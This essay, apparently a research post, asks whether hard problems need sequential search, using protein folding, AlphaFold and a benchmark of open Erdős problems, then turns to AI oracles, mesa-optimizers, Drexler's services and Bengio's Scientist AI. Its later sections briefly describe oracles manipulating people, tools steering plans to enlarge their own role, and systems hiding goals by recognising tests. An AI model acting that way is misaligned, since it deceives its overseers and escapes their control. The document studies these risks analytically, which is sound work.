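In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain could not find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 residues can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying 10¹³ of them every second would take about 10²⁷ years, but real proteins fold within seconds or even milliseconds. This contrast became known as Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal did not find folding mysterious. According to the review *Protein Structure Prediction*, he explained the speed by local interactions, in which nearby residues form stable pieces early and so rule out most of the remaining shapes. Rose (2021), in *Protein folding*, describes the paradox as a rough calculation showing only that proteins do not search at random.

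Zwanzig and colleagues showed with a simple model that a small energy bias toward the correct positions removes Levinthal's paradox. Suppose each residue has one correct position and two wrong ones, and each wrong position has enough extra energy to make it 0.135 times as likely as the correct one. Each residue is then in its correct position 79% of the time, and all 100 residues in a chain are correct at once in about one arrangement in 25 billion. At 10¹³ arrangements a second, the chain reaches the fully correct arrangement in a few milliseconds.

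*Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) reviews more realistic theories. In one, folding spreads outward from a nucleus, and the main barrier comes from the boundary between the folded part and the rest. The surface of a ball of L residues is proportional to L^(2/3), so the estimates of folding time in *Life in Phases* run from 10 nanoseconds × exp(0.5 L^(2/3)) to 10 nanoseconds × exp(1.5 L^(2/3)). For 100 residues, that is between half a millisecond and 12 days. For 1,000 residues, even the lower estimate is over a million years, which is presumably why long proteins fold in separate sections, called domains.

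Complexity theory gave another reason for pessimism. The hydrophobic-polar (HP) model simplifies a protein to a chain of two types of residue, H, which avoids water, and P, which does not. The chain lies on a grid and never crosses itself. *An ant colony optimisation algorithm* defines its energy as minus the number of pairs of H's that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. The chain HPPH has energy 0 when it is straight and −1 when it bends into a U, which brings its two H's together. Finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard, as Berger and Leighton proved for a cubic grid in 1998 and Crescenzi and colleagues proved for a square grid the same year. *A hybrid approach to protein folding problem* adds that similar models on more general grids are also NP-hard.

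These worst-case proofs rely on specially built sequences whose best fold would reveal the answer to a problem already known to be hard. They don't cover natural proteins, which evolution has kept because they reach a stable shape quickly. A protein that took a million years to fold would be useless to a cell. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (2026) says real folding is probably not NP-complete, since chains follow an energy landscape and never visit most shapes, though it also mentions the possibility that AlphaFold's success is a hint that P equals NP.

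For the lattice problem, *On the protein folding problem in 2D-triangular lattices* (Islam and Rahman, 2013) also gives a polynomial-time approximation method whose expected score approaches the best possible as the number of H's grows. A nearly optimal score is less useful here than in routing, because two folds with almost the same energy can have completely different shapes.

### From a sequence to a shape in 192 blocks

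The direct way to predict a fold is to simulate the physics. A simulation usually advances in steps of about two femtoseconds, so a millisecond of folding takes 500 billion steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Small errors in the model of the forces also make prediction harder.

Protein structure can also be inferred from evolution. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may survive only if the other becomes smaller. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers began to turn to such statistical methods around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy. *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes how the first AlphaFold, from 2018, used a network to predict the distances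 between residues and then adjusted a shape step by step until it fitted them. AlphaFold 2 outputs the coordinates directly, without this separate optimisation.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the calculation. It has five stages:

- Standard programs search databases for related sequences and line them up in a multiple sequence alignment. One of the databases covers 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. If laboratories have already solved the structures of a few relatives, the network receives those as well.
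- The network sets up one array for the alignment and another, the pair representation, with a vector for every pair of residues. A chain of 384 residues has 147,456 such vectors.
- Both arrays pass through 48 blocks, which together form the Evoformer. In each block, the alignment updates the pairs and the pairs guide attention within the alignment. Further updates combine pairs in triangles. If residue i is 5 Å from k and k is 6 Å from j, then i and j can be at most 11 Å apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre).
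- A structure module treats each residue as a rigid piece that can move freely. It starts with all the pieces at the same point and moves them into place over several rounds.
- The network then takes its own output as an additional input and runs again. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling. With three repeats there are four passes in total.

AlphaFold 2 passes through its 48 blocks four times, and each block applies nine updates in sequence, so the longest chain has about 1,700 updates, plus those in the structure module. This number is the same for a protein of 100 residues and one of 2,000, so AlphaFold 2 has constant depth in the same sense as a transformer's forward pass. Longer proteins need more width, and the running time of a single model grows from 0.6 minutes for 256 residues to 2.1 hours for 2,500. Simulating even a nanosecond of folding would take a few hundred times as many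 dependent updates.

AlphaFold 2 was tested blind in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that scores predictions against structures laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best of the 146 entries. This measure excludes the worst 5% of residues in each protein, so a few badly wrong parts would not show up. The error over all atoms was 1.5 Å, compared with 3.5 Å for the next best entry. On 3,144 chains published after the training data, none of which closely resembled a training structure, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å.

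### How much of the depth a protein needs

To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, the network reached the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the predicted structure changed several times and settled only near the end of the network. ORF8 has 106 residues, so the depth a protein needs depends on more than its length.

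Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, followed the same process in OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, with recycling switched off. They fitted formulas that estimate the final distances between residues from the pair representation after each block, and rebuilt rough structures from those distances. By block 9, the rebuilt structures had the right overall fold on average. One of the formulas explained 50% of the variation in distances at the start, 83% at block 18, 84% at block 33 and 93% at the end, so most of the improvement came in two stages, before block 18 and after block 33.

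Violations of the triangle inequality in the estimated distances also peaked twice, at layers 6 to 10 and at layers 30 to 34, and fell after each peak. Khire and colleagues suggest that the network alternates between matching evolutionary information and correcting the geometry. They included only proteins that OpenFold predicts well, so hard cases like ORF8 may settle much later.

### A learned energy function or recalled patterns

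AlphaFold 2 may be accurate because it has learned something close to an energy function, which scores any shape by how stable it would be. If so, the alignment solves the search problem by locating roughly the right region, and later blocks and recycling improve the shape from there. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) tested this idea in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* by leaving out the alignment. They gave the network a protein's sequence and a candidate structure, known as a decoy, and used the network's confidence as a score. The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each.

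| Scoring method | Rank correlation with the decoy's true quality | Average quality of the top-ranked decoy (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2's confidence | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built for this task | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

The network can therefore judge a shape without evolutionary evidence about that protein. Accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences but hardly improves beyond about 100, so Jumper and colleagues similarly suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the coarse structure but can refine it without relying on the alignment much.

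Experiments inside the networks also show that they respond to physical properties. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied three predictors, OpenFold, ESMFold and Boltz-1. They took a region that normally forms two helices and altered its vectors in the early blocks so that they represented one half as positively charged and the other as negatively charged. In all three networks, this could turn the region into a hairpin, in which two strands lie side by side. In ESMFold, giving both strands of a real hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å apart. Real charges attract and repel in this way, but the networks could have learned this as a pattern, because opposite charges often face each other in known structures.

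The other explanation is that the networks recall evolutionary and structural patterns without any general model of folding physics. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, compared the intermediate structures produced by eight programs with laboratory measurements. For 170 proteins, they tested whether the programs' trajectories could be used to distinguish proteins that fold in one step from those that pass through intermediate shapes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, seven of the programs scored between 0.56 and 0.68, while chain length alone scored 0.74. AlphaFold 2, for which they had only one trajectory per protein, did about as well as the best of the others. For most of the programs, the trajectories also did not match measured folding speeds.

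These results are good evidence that the programs do not simulate folding, but much weaker evidence that they have not learned an energy function. A method can rank final shapes correctly without reproducing the folding pathway, and nobody trained these programs on pathways.

Fold-switching proteins are a better test because each sequence has two stable shapes, and an accurate energy function should score both well. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The programs succeeded on 35% of the fold switchers that were probably in the training data and on one of seven confirmed fold switchers outside it. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025)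 examines the same question with CFold, which has AlphaFold 2's architecture but was trained on fewer structures.

According to *Fold-switching proteins* (2025), the models miss the second shape even when the alignment clearly contains evidence for it, so missing evidence does not explain all of these failures. Some researchers make AlphaFold 2 find alternative shapes by deleting sequences from the alignment, which weakens the evidence for the dominant shape. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* attributes the successes of such methods to sophisticated pattern recognition rather than a learned energy function.

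In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested newer models that predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it, called a ligand. They changed the protein's binding site and the ligand in ways that should have affected binding, and the predictions differed notably from what physics implies. An energy function that covered these interactions should have responded to the changes.

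The two explanations overlap. AlphaFold 2 may have learned to score how plausible a structure is, given the structures in its training data. For ordinary proteins, this score would closely match physical stability, because laboratories mostly solve stable structures. It would be unreliable for a protein's second shape and for altered binding sites, which are rare in the data. The ranking test and the fold-switching failures are both consistent with this.

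### Proteins with few relatives, and complexes

AlphaFold 2's accuracy depends on the number of related sequences mainly when that number is below a threshold. When Jumper and colleagues removed either of two large databases of environmental sequences, average accuracy at CASP14 fell by less than one point out of 100. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, with small changes for most proteins and losses of over 20 points for a few, which presumably had too few related sequences left.

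Newer systems can store some of this evolutionary information in their weights. ESMFold works from a single sequence, using a language model trained on protein sequences in place of an alignment. In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released a successor, ESMFold2, built on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. By Biohub's own account, it leads standard benchmarks for predicting how proteins bind each other. Training such a model once avoids a database search for each protein, but it does not provide evolutionary evidence for a protein that has no relatives.

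AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends on contact with other chains. Later systems such as AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 predict the structures of whole complexes, including those with DNA, RNA and small molecules. In July 2026, The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reported that researchers had added almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes to the public AlphaFold database.

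High scores on complexes may depend on similar examples in the training data. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) cites a success rate of 80.5% (error below 2 Å) for AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of proteins with bound ligands. The rate rises to 93.2% if the user specifies the binding pocket, so part of the remaining difficulty is finding the pocket. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt et al., 2026) tested four leading methods on 2,600 complexes published after the methods' training data, and concluded that they largely memorise how ligands sat in the training structures, which limits their use in designing new drugs.

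Better data can raise accuracy without changing the network's depth. In September 2026, Inc. Russia reported that five drug companies had further trained OpenFold3, an open equivalent of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins with bound ligands. On 1,056 test structures, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half. The open model Boltz-2 scored about 40%. Independent researchers have not yet reviewed the work and cannot freely test the model, but the gain suggests that a shortage of relevant examples caused much of the earlier inaccuracy.

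### Sampling many candidates

Even AlphaFold 2 did a little runtime search. Its developers ran five versions of the network on each protein and kept the prediction with the highest confidence. During CASP14 they also ran the Evoformer several times per prediction with different random selections from the alignment, but later found that a single run was about as accurate and eight times faster. Predictions for most single proteins were already so accurate that extra computation of this kind could improve them only slightly.

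Predictions of protein complexes benefit more from extra computation. Most newer predictors are diffusion models, which can generate different structures from different random starting points. According to *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*, a November 2026 article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the company Geodesic Intelligence reports that its model NovaAtom-Lite succeeds on 79% of tests with antibodies bound to their targets, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3. The company also reports that the model's success rate rose when it generated more candidates and ranked them by its own confidence.

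A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories at CASP17 in November 2026 (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Xinhua news agency). The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, evaluates the structures they produce and selects the best. It also uses additional evolutionary data, so the result does not show how much of the advantage came from sampling.

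The benefit of sampling depends on how well the best attempt is selected. Suppose a model gets a hard complex right in 10% of attempts. With 25 independent attempts, at least one will be right 93% of the time, but choosing among them at random still succeeds only 10% of the time. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) reviews several attempts to improve the confidence scores that predictors use for this choice. The problem is greater for general-purpose AI agents. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coding agents predicted structures within a time limit. They did reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without them, and they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

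Larger assemblies may need a more structured search. The survey *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) describes how Elofsson and colleagues used a tree search to assemble large complexes, because the accuracy of AlphaFold's version for complexes fell quickly with three or more chains. They predicted the parts with the network and used the search to combine them, much as a game program combines a network with a search through moves.

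### Why folding had a shortcut

Protein folding shows that a problem with an enormous number of candidate answers may not require a search, even when the general problem is NP-hard. It also shows that a shallow computation can predict the end point of a long serial process well. Most proteins reach the same shape from many different unfolded starting shapes, so the final shape depends little on the details of the path. In a circuit built from billiard balls, by contrast, one changed collision can change the result.

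AlphaFold 2 also had training data of a kind that few search problems have. Before it was trained, laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, often spending months or years on each one. The proteins folded physically, so researchers only had to measure the result, whereas labels for hard satisfiability formulas have to come from slow solvers.

The alignment is just as unusual. It gives the network evidence about the particular protein being predicted, from related sequences that fold into much the same shape. A new satisfiability formula or mathematical conjecture does not come with thousands of close variants that share its solution.

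Success with natural proteins is therefore weak evidence about search problems that lack both advantages. Results within the field are a more useful guide. The same kind of network did well on single proteins but needed more data and many samples for antibodies and new ligands. As in routing, the learned shortcut worked best on cases that resembled the training data.

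## Whether the most valuable questions to an AI oracle need sequential search

An AI oracle is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* because a superintelligent AI with flawed goals could do great harm if it acted freely. They found that even an oracle would be hard to control.

The computation behind each answer affects how useful and how safe an oracle could be. An oracle that answered everything in one forward pass would be fast and use little compute, but each answer could contain only a limited number of dependent steps. If the most valuable questions need hours of trial and error, a useful oracle would have to try ideas, test them and build on the results, much as AI agents do when they choose and take actions by themselves to reach a goal.

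### Questions without a stored answer

A question is often valuable because nobody has answered it. A network can recall a known theorem from its training text, but it cannot recall a proof that nobody has found.

In 1931 the mathematician Paul Erdős began working on a problem about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A computer can check a set of ten numbers almost instantly by comparing its 1,024 subset sums. But there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten numbers up to 500, and to answer Erdős's question someone has to find a way to build sets whose largest number becomes an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ as n grows, or prove that none exists.

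New designs and plans raise the same difficulty, because they have to fit circumstances absent from the training data. Planning under uncertainty is P-complete when the environment is part of the question, so a shallow method probably can't solve every case.

Research adds another kind of dependence, since the best next experiment depends on the last result. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites results on how much a learner gains by choosing its own data. Suppose a drug works only above some dose, and a researcher wants to find that dose to within a thousandth of the possible range. Trying doses at random would take on the order of a thousand tests. Halving the range each time takes ten, but the researcher has to run them one after another.

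Gwern uses such examples to argue that "tool AIs", which only supply information, will lose to agents. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which parts of a question need more work and when to stop, whereas the length of a single pass is fixed. Gwern also proves that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. A tool is just an agent whose only action is answering, so an agent can match any tool where other actions don't help and beat it where they do. The proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when not to act. Gwern also counts a network's choice of how long to compute as an action, so an oracle can gain part of the advantage without acting on anything outside its own computation.

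### When training favours a model that searches

Training could give a network a search procedure that nobody programmed into it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on a goal it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers either. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs its own search a "mesa-optimizer".

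They measure search in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need completely different behaviour. Training can spend its bits on tuning the behaviour for each situation, or on building a search procedure that contributes x bits every time the network runs. If building that procedure costs f(x) bits, each situation receives

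(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each one 1,000 bits and the best mixture of tuning and search gives 1,002.5, so search is barely worth building. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits, while search alone gives 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and two of its assumptions matter here. First, it assumes that different situations need completely different behaviour, which is seldom true. The routing networks did well because what they learned from one map also helped with others, which in effect makes N small. Second, the formula lets x grow until training runs out of bits, although the paper notes that the computing power available at runtime also limits x. In a single pass, that limit is low for any search whose steps depend on each other. Hubinger and colleagues expect the ability to save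 and reread intermediate results to favour learned search, and written reasoning gives a transformer that ability.

Training tends to favour networks with a short description, and a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, since it favours working out useful rules in advance. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an optimiser. If this is right, a network that has to compute its answer in few layers would mostly hold rules worked out during training.

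Training must also be able to find the search procedure by small improvements. That could be difficult if the procedure is useless until most of it is in place, as seems to have happened with the multiplication networks.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues cited chess, Go and shogi as tasks where storing everything in advance doesn't scale, and thought a network trained directly on chess would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. DeepMind's chess transformer has since reached grandmaster level on Lichess almost entirely without programmed search. This weakens the example but doesn't refute the argument, because the network could have learned some search internally, and its training data came from an engine that searched.

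### The case for prediction, storage and bounded services

Many valuable questions require prediction or recall rather than a new proof. A doctor wants to know what a scan shows, and a chemist wants to know which of ten thousand compounds are worth testing. People ask such questions so often that a small gain on each one adds up. Even if a new proof is worth more than any single diagnosis, proofs are not necessarily worth more in total.

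A search also needs to succeed only once. After someone finds a proof, they can publish it, and later models can learn it from their training data. Everyone can then use the result without repeating the search. Methods can be learned this way too. For example, a network trained on moves selected by a search can play well without searching.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, which may include AI research itself. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service as something that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources and time. Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in a summary on the EA Forum), so he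 expects them to exist but does not think progress depends on them.

In a drug project, one service could propose molecules, another could predict which are toxic, and a third could plan how to make them. Each service could search as hard as its budget allows, but a chemist would decide at each stage what goes forward, so a person would make the long series of dependent decisions.

Gwern's objection is that people slow the chain down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, better software can never make the decision more than twice as fast. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, Gwern reports that from around 2007 more and more games were decided by the human partner's mistakes. How much the delay matters depends on what else takes time. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with an hour of computing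 and a day for a person to review the result. Removing the reviews would cut each stage from 25 hours to one. If each stage also needs six months in a laboratory, removing them would hardly shorten the project.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed alternative to an agent, called Scientist AI. Its world model proposes theories that could explain the data, giving more weight to those that fit well and are short. Its inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the plausible theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the answer should reflect both.

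Exact averaging is infeasible in most cases. It's fairly easy to work out how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but working out how likely rain is when the grass is wet requires considering every combination of other explanations, such as snow and sprinklers. Bengio and colleagues would use amortisation, which means training a network to approximate the result.

They expect this to work because a description of the world is often much shorter than the calculations needed to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but strong play takes a large network. Developers can also use a world model to generate as many practice questions as their budget allows, so computing power limits the network's accuracy more than the supply of real data does.

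Finding the right theory is harder to do in advance. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but must visit every spot to be sure of having found them all. They propose to partly address this by giving the system all existing human theories, which guarantees only that it does no worse than people at considering known ideas. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on narrow theories short enough for a network much smaller than leading AI models to generate.

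Bengio and colleagues also want the system to be able to spend extra time on a question by writing out explanations, arguments and proofs. Their proposal therefore keeps search, but does most of it during training and limits the rest to reasoning that doesn't act on anything.

### Length, breadth, checking and goals

People on both sides often use "search" for several things at once. A task can need a long chain of dependent steps, or a great many candidates, or both. It can have answers that are cheap or expensive to check. Whether the system that does the task pursues goals of its own is a separate matter again. These features vary independently:

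| Task | Serial length | Breadth of search | Checking an answer | Acts towards a goal by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivest's time-lock puzzle | Trillions of squarings | None | As slow as solving it, unless the solver supplies a proof | No |
| Satisfiability with 100 variables | Short for each candidate | Up to 2¹⁰⁰ candidates | Almost instant | No |
| Finding a driving route | Moderate | Many routes | Quick, if the traffic data are right | No |
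| Proving an open conjecture | Unknown, probably long | Very large | Quick once the proof is in a form that a computer can read | No |
| Ranking possible drugs with a trained predictor | One pass each | Many molecules | Years of trials | No |
| High-frequency share trading | Short | Small | Quick | Yes |

Adding machines lets a search cover more candidates at once, but it can't shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the last. A wide search also needs a quick way to identify the good candidate. In drug research, candidates are easy to generate but trials are slow, so a better oracle would mainly need better judgement about which candidates will work.

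The driving route shows how search differs from agency. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The program scores several routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. It may well count as an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but its objective doesn't depend on whether anyone follows its advice. The trading program, by contrast, acts with very little search.

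The Alignment Forum's article on oracle AI describes one argument that the line is less clear than this. In this argument, an oracle has to pick the few correct beliefs out of a great many wrong ones, which makes it an optimisation process whose goal is correct belief. This seems true but doesn't settle much, because a process can aim at correct answers without trying to change the world to make its answers correct. The danger would come from a system that did try to change the world in this way, for example by steering people towards easy questions.

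*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan will tend to give the tool a larger role, because the tool is one of the best resources available. This is a problem for anyone who carries out an oracle's optimal plans without much thought. It does not apply to a request for a proof or a molecule, and a person can still refuse the plan.

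Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to expect coherent goals, but say in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Other features of a system seem more relevant to agency. Bengio and colleagues leave several of them out of Scientist AI, which has no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation, and whose only "actions" are the probabilities it gives as answers. Such a system could still search for days on one question. Long searches do create practical pressure toward agency, because a system usually searches better if it can run code, keep notes and hand out subtasks, and agents use the same tools.

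### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics provides the best recent test, because some open problems are plainly valuable to researchers and no model can have stored the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI models on 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult among those still open in August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran the tests. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

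Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, an average of roughly $10,000 of computing per solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers all its attempts on these five problems.

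| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets with different sums) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 (colouring nearly two-colourable graphs) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 (trees inside graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
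| 571 (graphs that avoid a given pattern) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The model needed hours to answer each of these questions, so the case for search at runtime looks strong for questions of this kind. A single pass could guess whether a conjecture is true and be right about half the time, but mathematicians want a proof.

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, out of more than $220,000 for all attempts, which suggests that most of the computing was spent on attempts that failed. This is typical of a search where nobody can tell in advance which problems can be solved.

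GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on two problems, some of the time on three, and never on 56 others, which it tried two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. If it had had a one-in-three chance of solving each of those 56 on every attempt, only about 17 should have remained unsolved. So for most of the problems, more attempts of the same kind would probably have achieved little. A much longer search or a better model might do better.

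The model's training mattered at least as much as the search. The four older models made 272 attempts under the same limits and solved nothing, although a dollar buys different amounts of computation from different models. If search alone were enough, they should have solved at least the problem that GPT-6 Astra once solved for $47. Plausibly, training made the model better at choosing which ideas to try, which is what amortisation is supposed to do. If so, neither search nor amortisation is enough on its own.

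Bloom's account of problem 74 fits this reading. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that colouring a graph so that linked points differ can take infinitely many colours, even when the graph is very close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the graph is close enough to two-colourable. Bloom describes the argument as elementary, and his first impression is that the six successful attempts contain three distinct arguments. There were several short proofs, and the work was in finding one.

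The working times don't show how much of the search was serial, because the system could delegate parts of a problem to copies of itself, which may have worked in parallel. Some of the effort went into writing the proof in Lean, which can be far harder than having the idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a known result that nobody had written in Lean. An oracle that only had to convince a mathematician might need much less time.

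Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. But it is hard to say whether the additional solutions came from a better model or a larger search without knowing the number of attempts and the cost behind that release. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that announcements report successes and leave out failures.

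The list isn't a fair sample of valuable questions either. Bloom chose problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the list was bound to favour questions that need search. He also notes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Solving those was much closer to recall, although they were open problems too.

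### Where one pass is enough

The strongest evidence that the most valuable questions don't need sequential search comes from the natural sciences. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of most single proteins well with almost no search at runtime.

Bengio and colleagues' account of scientific theories helps explain where this should work. The equations of quantum physics are short, but using them to calculate the properties of a large molecule is infeasible. Chemistry provides rougher rules that need much less computation, and biology provides rougher ones still. A trained network can similarly give up generality for quick answers within the range of its training data. This suits questions such as "what will this molecule do?", where the same regularities apply repeatedly.

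The reverse question is usually harder. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins of 100 residues, and a researcher who wants one that blocks a particular virus has to find it among them. A one-pass predictor doesn't replace this search, but it makes the search practical by checking each candidate in minutes instead of months. A second network that learned to propose good candidates could shrink the search further.

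### Experiments that could settle the disagreement

Nobody seems to have measured how much of an oracle's value lies in questions with no stored answer, but AI companies have the data to do so. One could take a large sample of questions that people pay to have answered, and have the same model answer each one immediately and again after a long search. If experts couldn't tell the two answers apart for most questions, or didn't care about the difference, the argument for search would apply only to a small minority of questions, though perhaps a very valuable one.

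Another disagreement concerns how far training can replace search on new problems. FrontierMath Erdős could provide evidence over time, because Epoch AI can restrict comparisons to problems that were still unsolved when each model's training data ended. If later models solve equally difficult problems for $5 where GPT-6 Astra needed $200, then stored skill is replacing search. If the cost per solution stays about the same and only the number of solutions rises, stored skill and search are growing together. The test's weak point is judging whether two open problems are equally difficult.

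It would be easier to find out whether the search has to be long or merely broad. Researchers could give one model the same total budget as a single long attempt, as ten attempts a tenth as long, or as ten copies that can exchange notes only at the end. Problems the model solves only in the long attempt would be good candidates for needing serial work. Adamczewski and Bloom call for systematic experiments on larger budgets and more attempts, though they don't propose separating the two in this way. Epoch AI already runs each model four times per problem on its other set of open problems, with up to a million tokens of output each time, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

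Drexler's services and Gwern's agents could be compared on the same research projects. One team would give each project to a single continuous agent, and another would divide it among bounded services, with a person approving each handover. The projects should include some with slow laboratory work and some done entirely on computers, because waiting for people affects the two kinds very differently. I would guess that services do much worse than the agent on the computer projects and hardly any worse on the laboratory ones, but no results are available.

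The hardest question is whether long searches tend to produce goals that persist after the oracle has answered. Behaviour can provide only indirect evidence, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal computation, which researchers can't yet read reliably. An oracle's answer about a theorem or a past event should be the same whether or not it expects anyone to act on it. Differences that consistently favoured some outcome in the world would be a warning sign. Finding no differences would be weaker evidence, because a system capable of pursuing hidden goals might also recognise the test.
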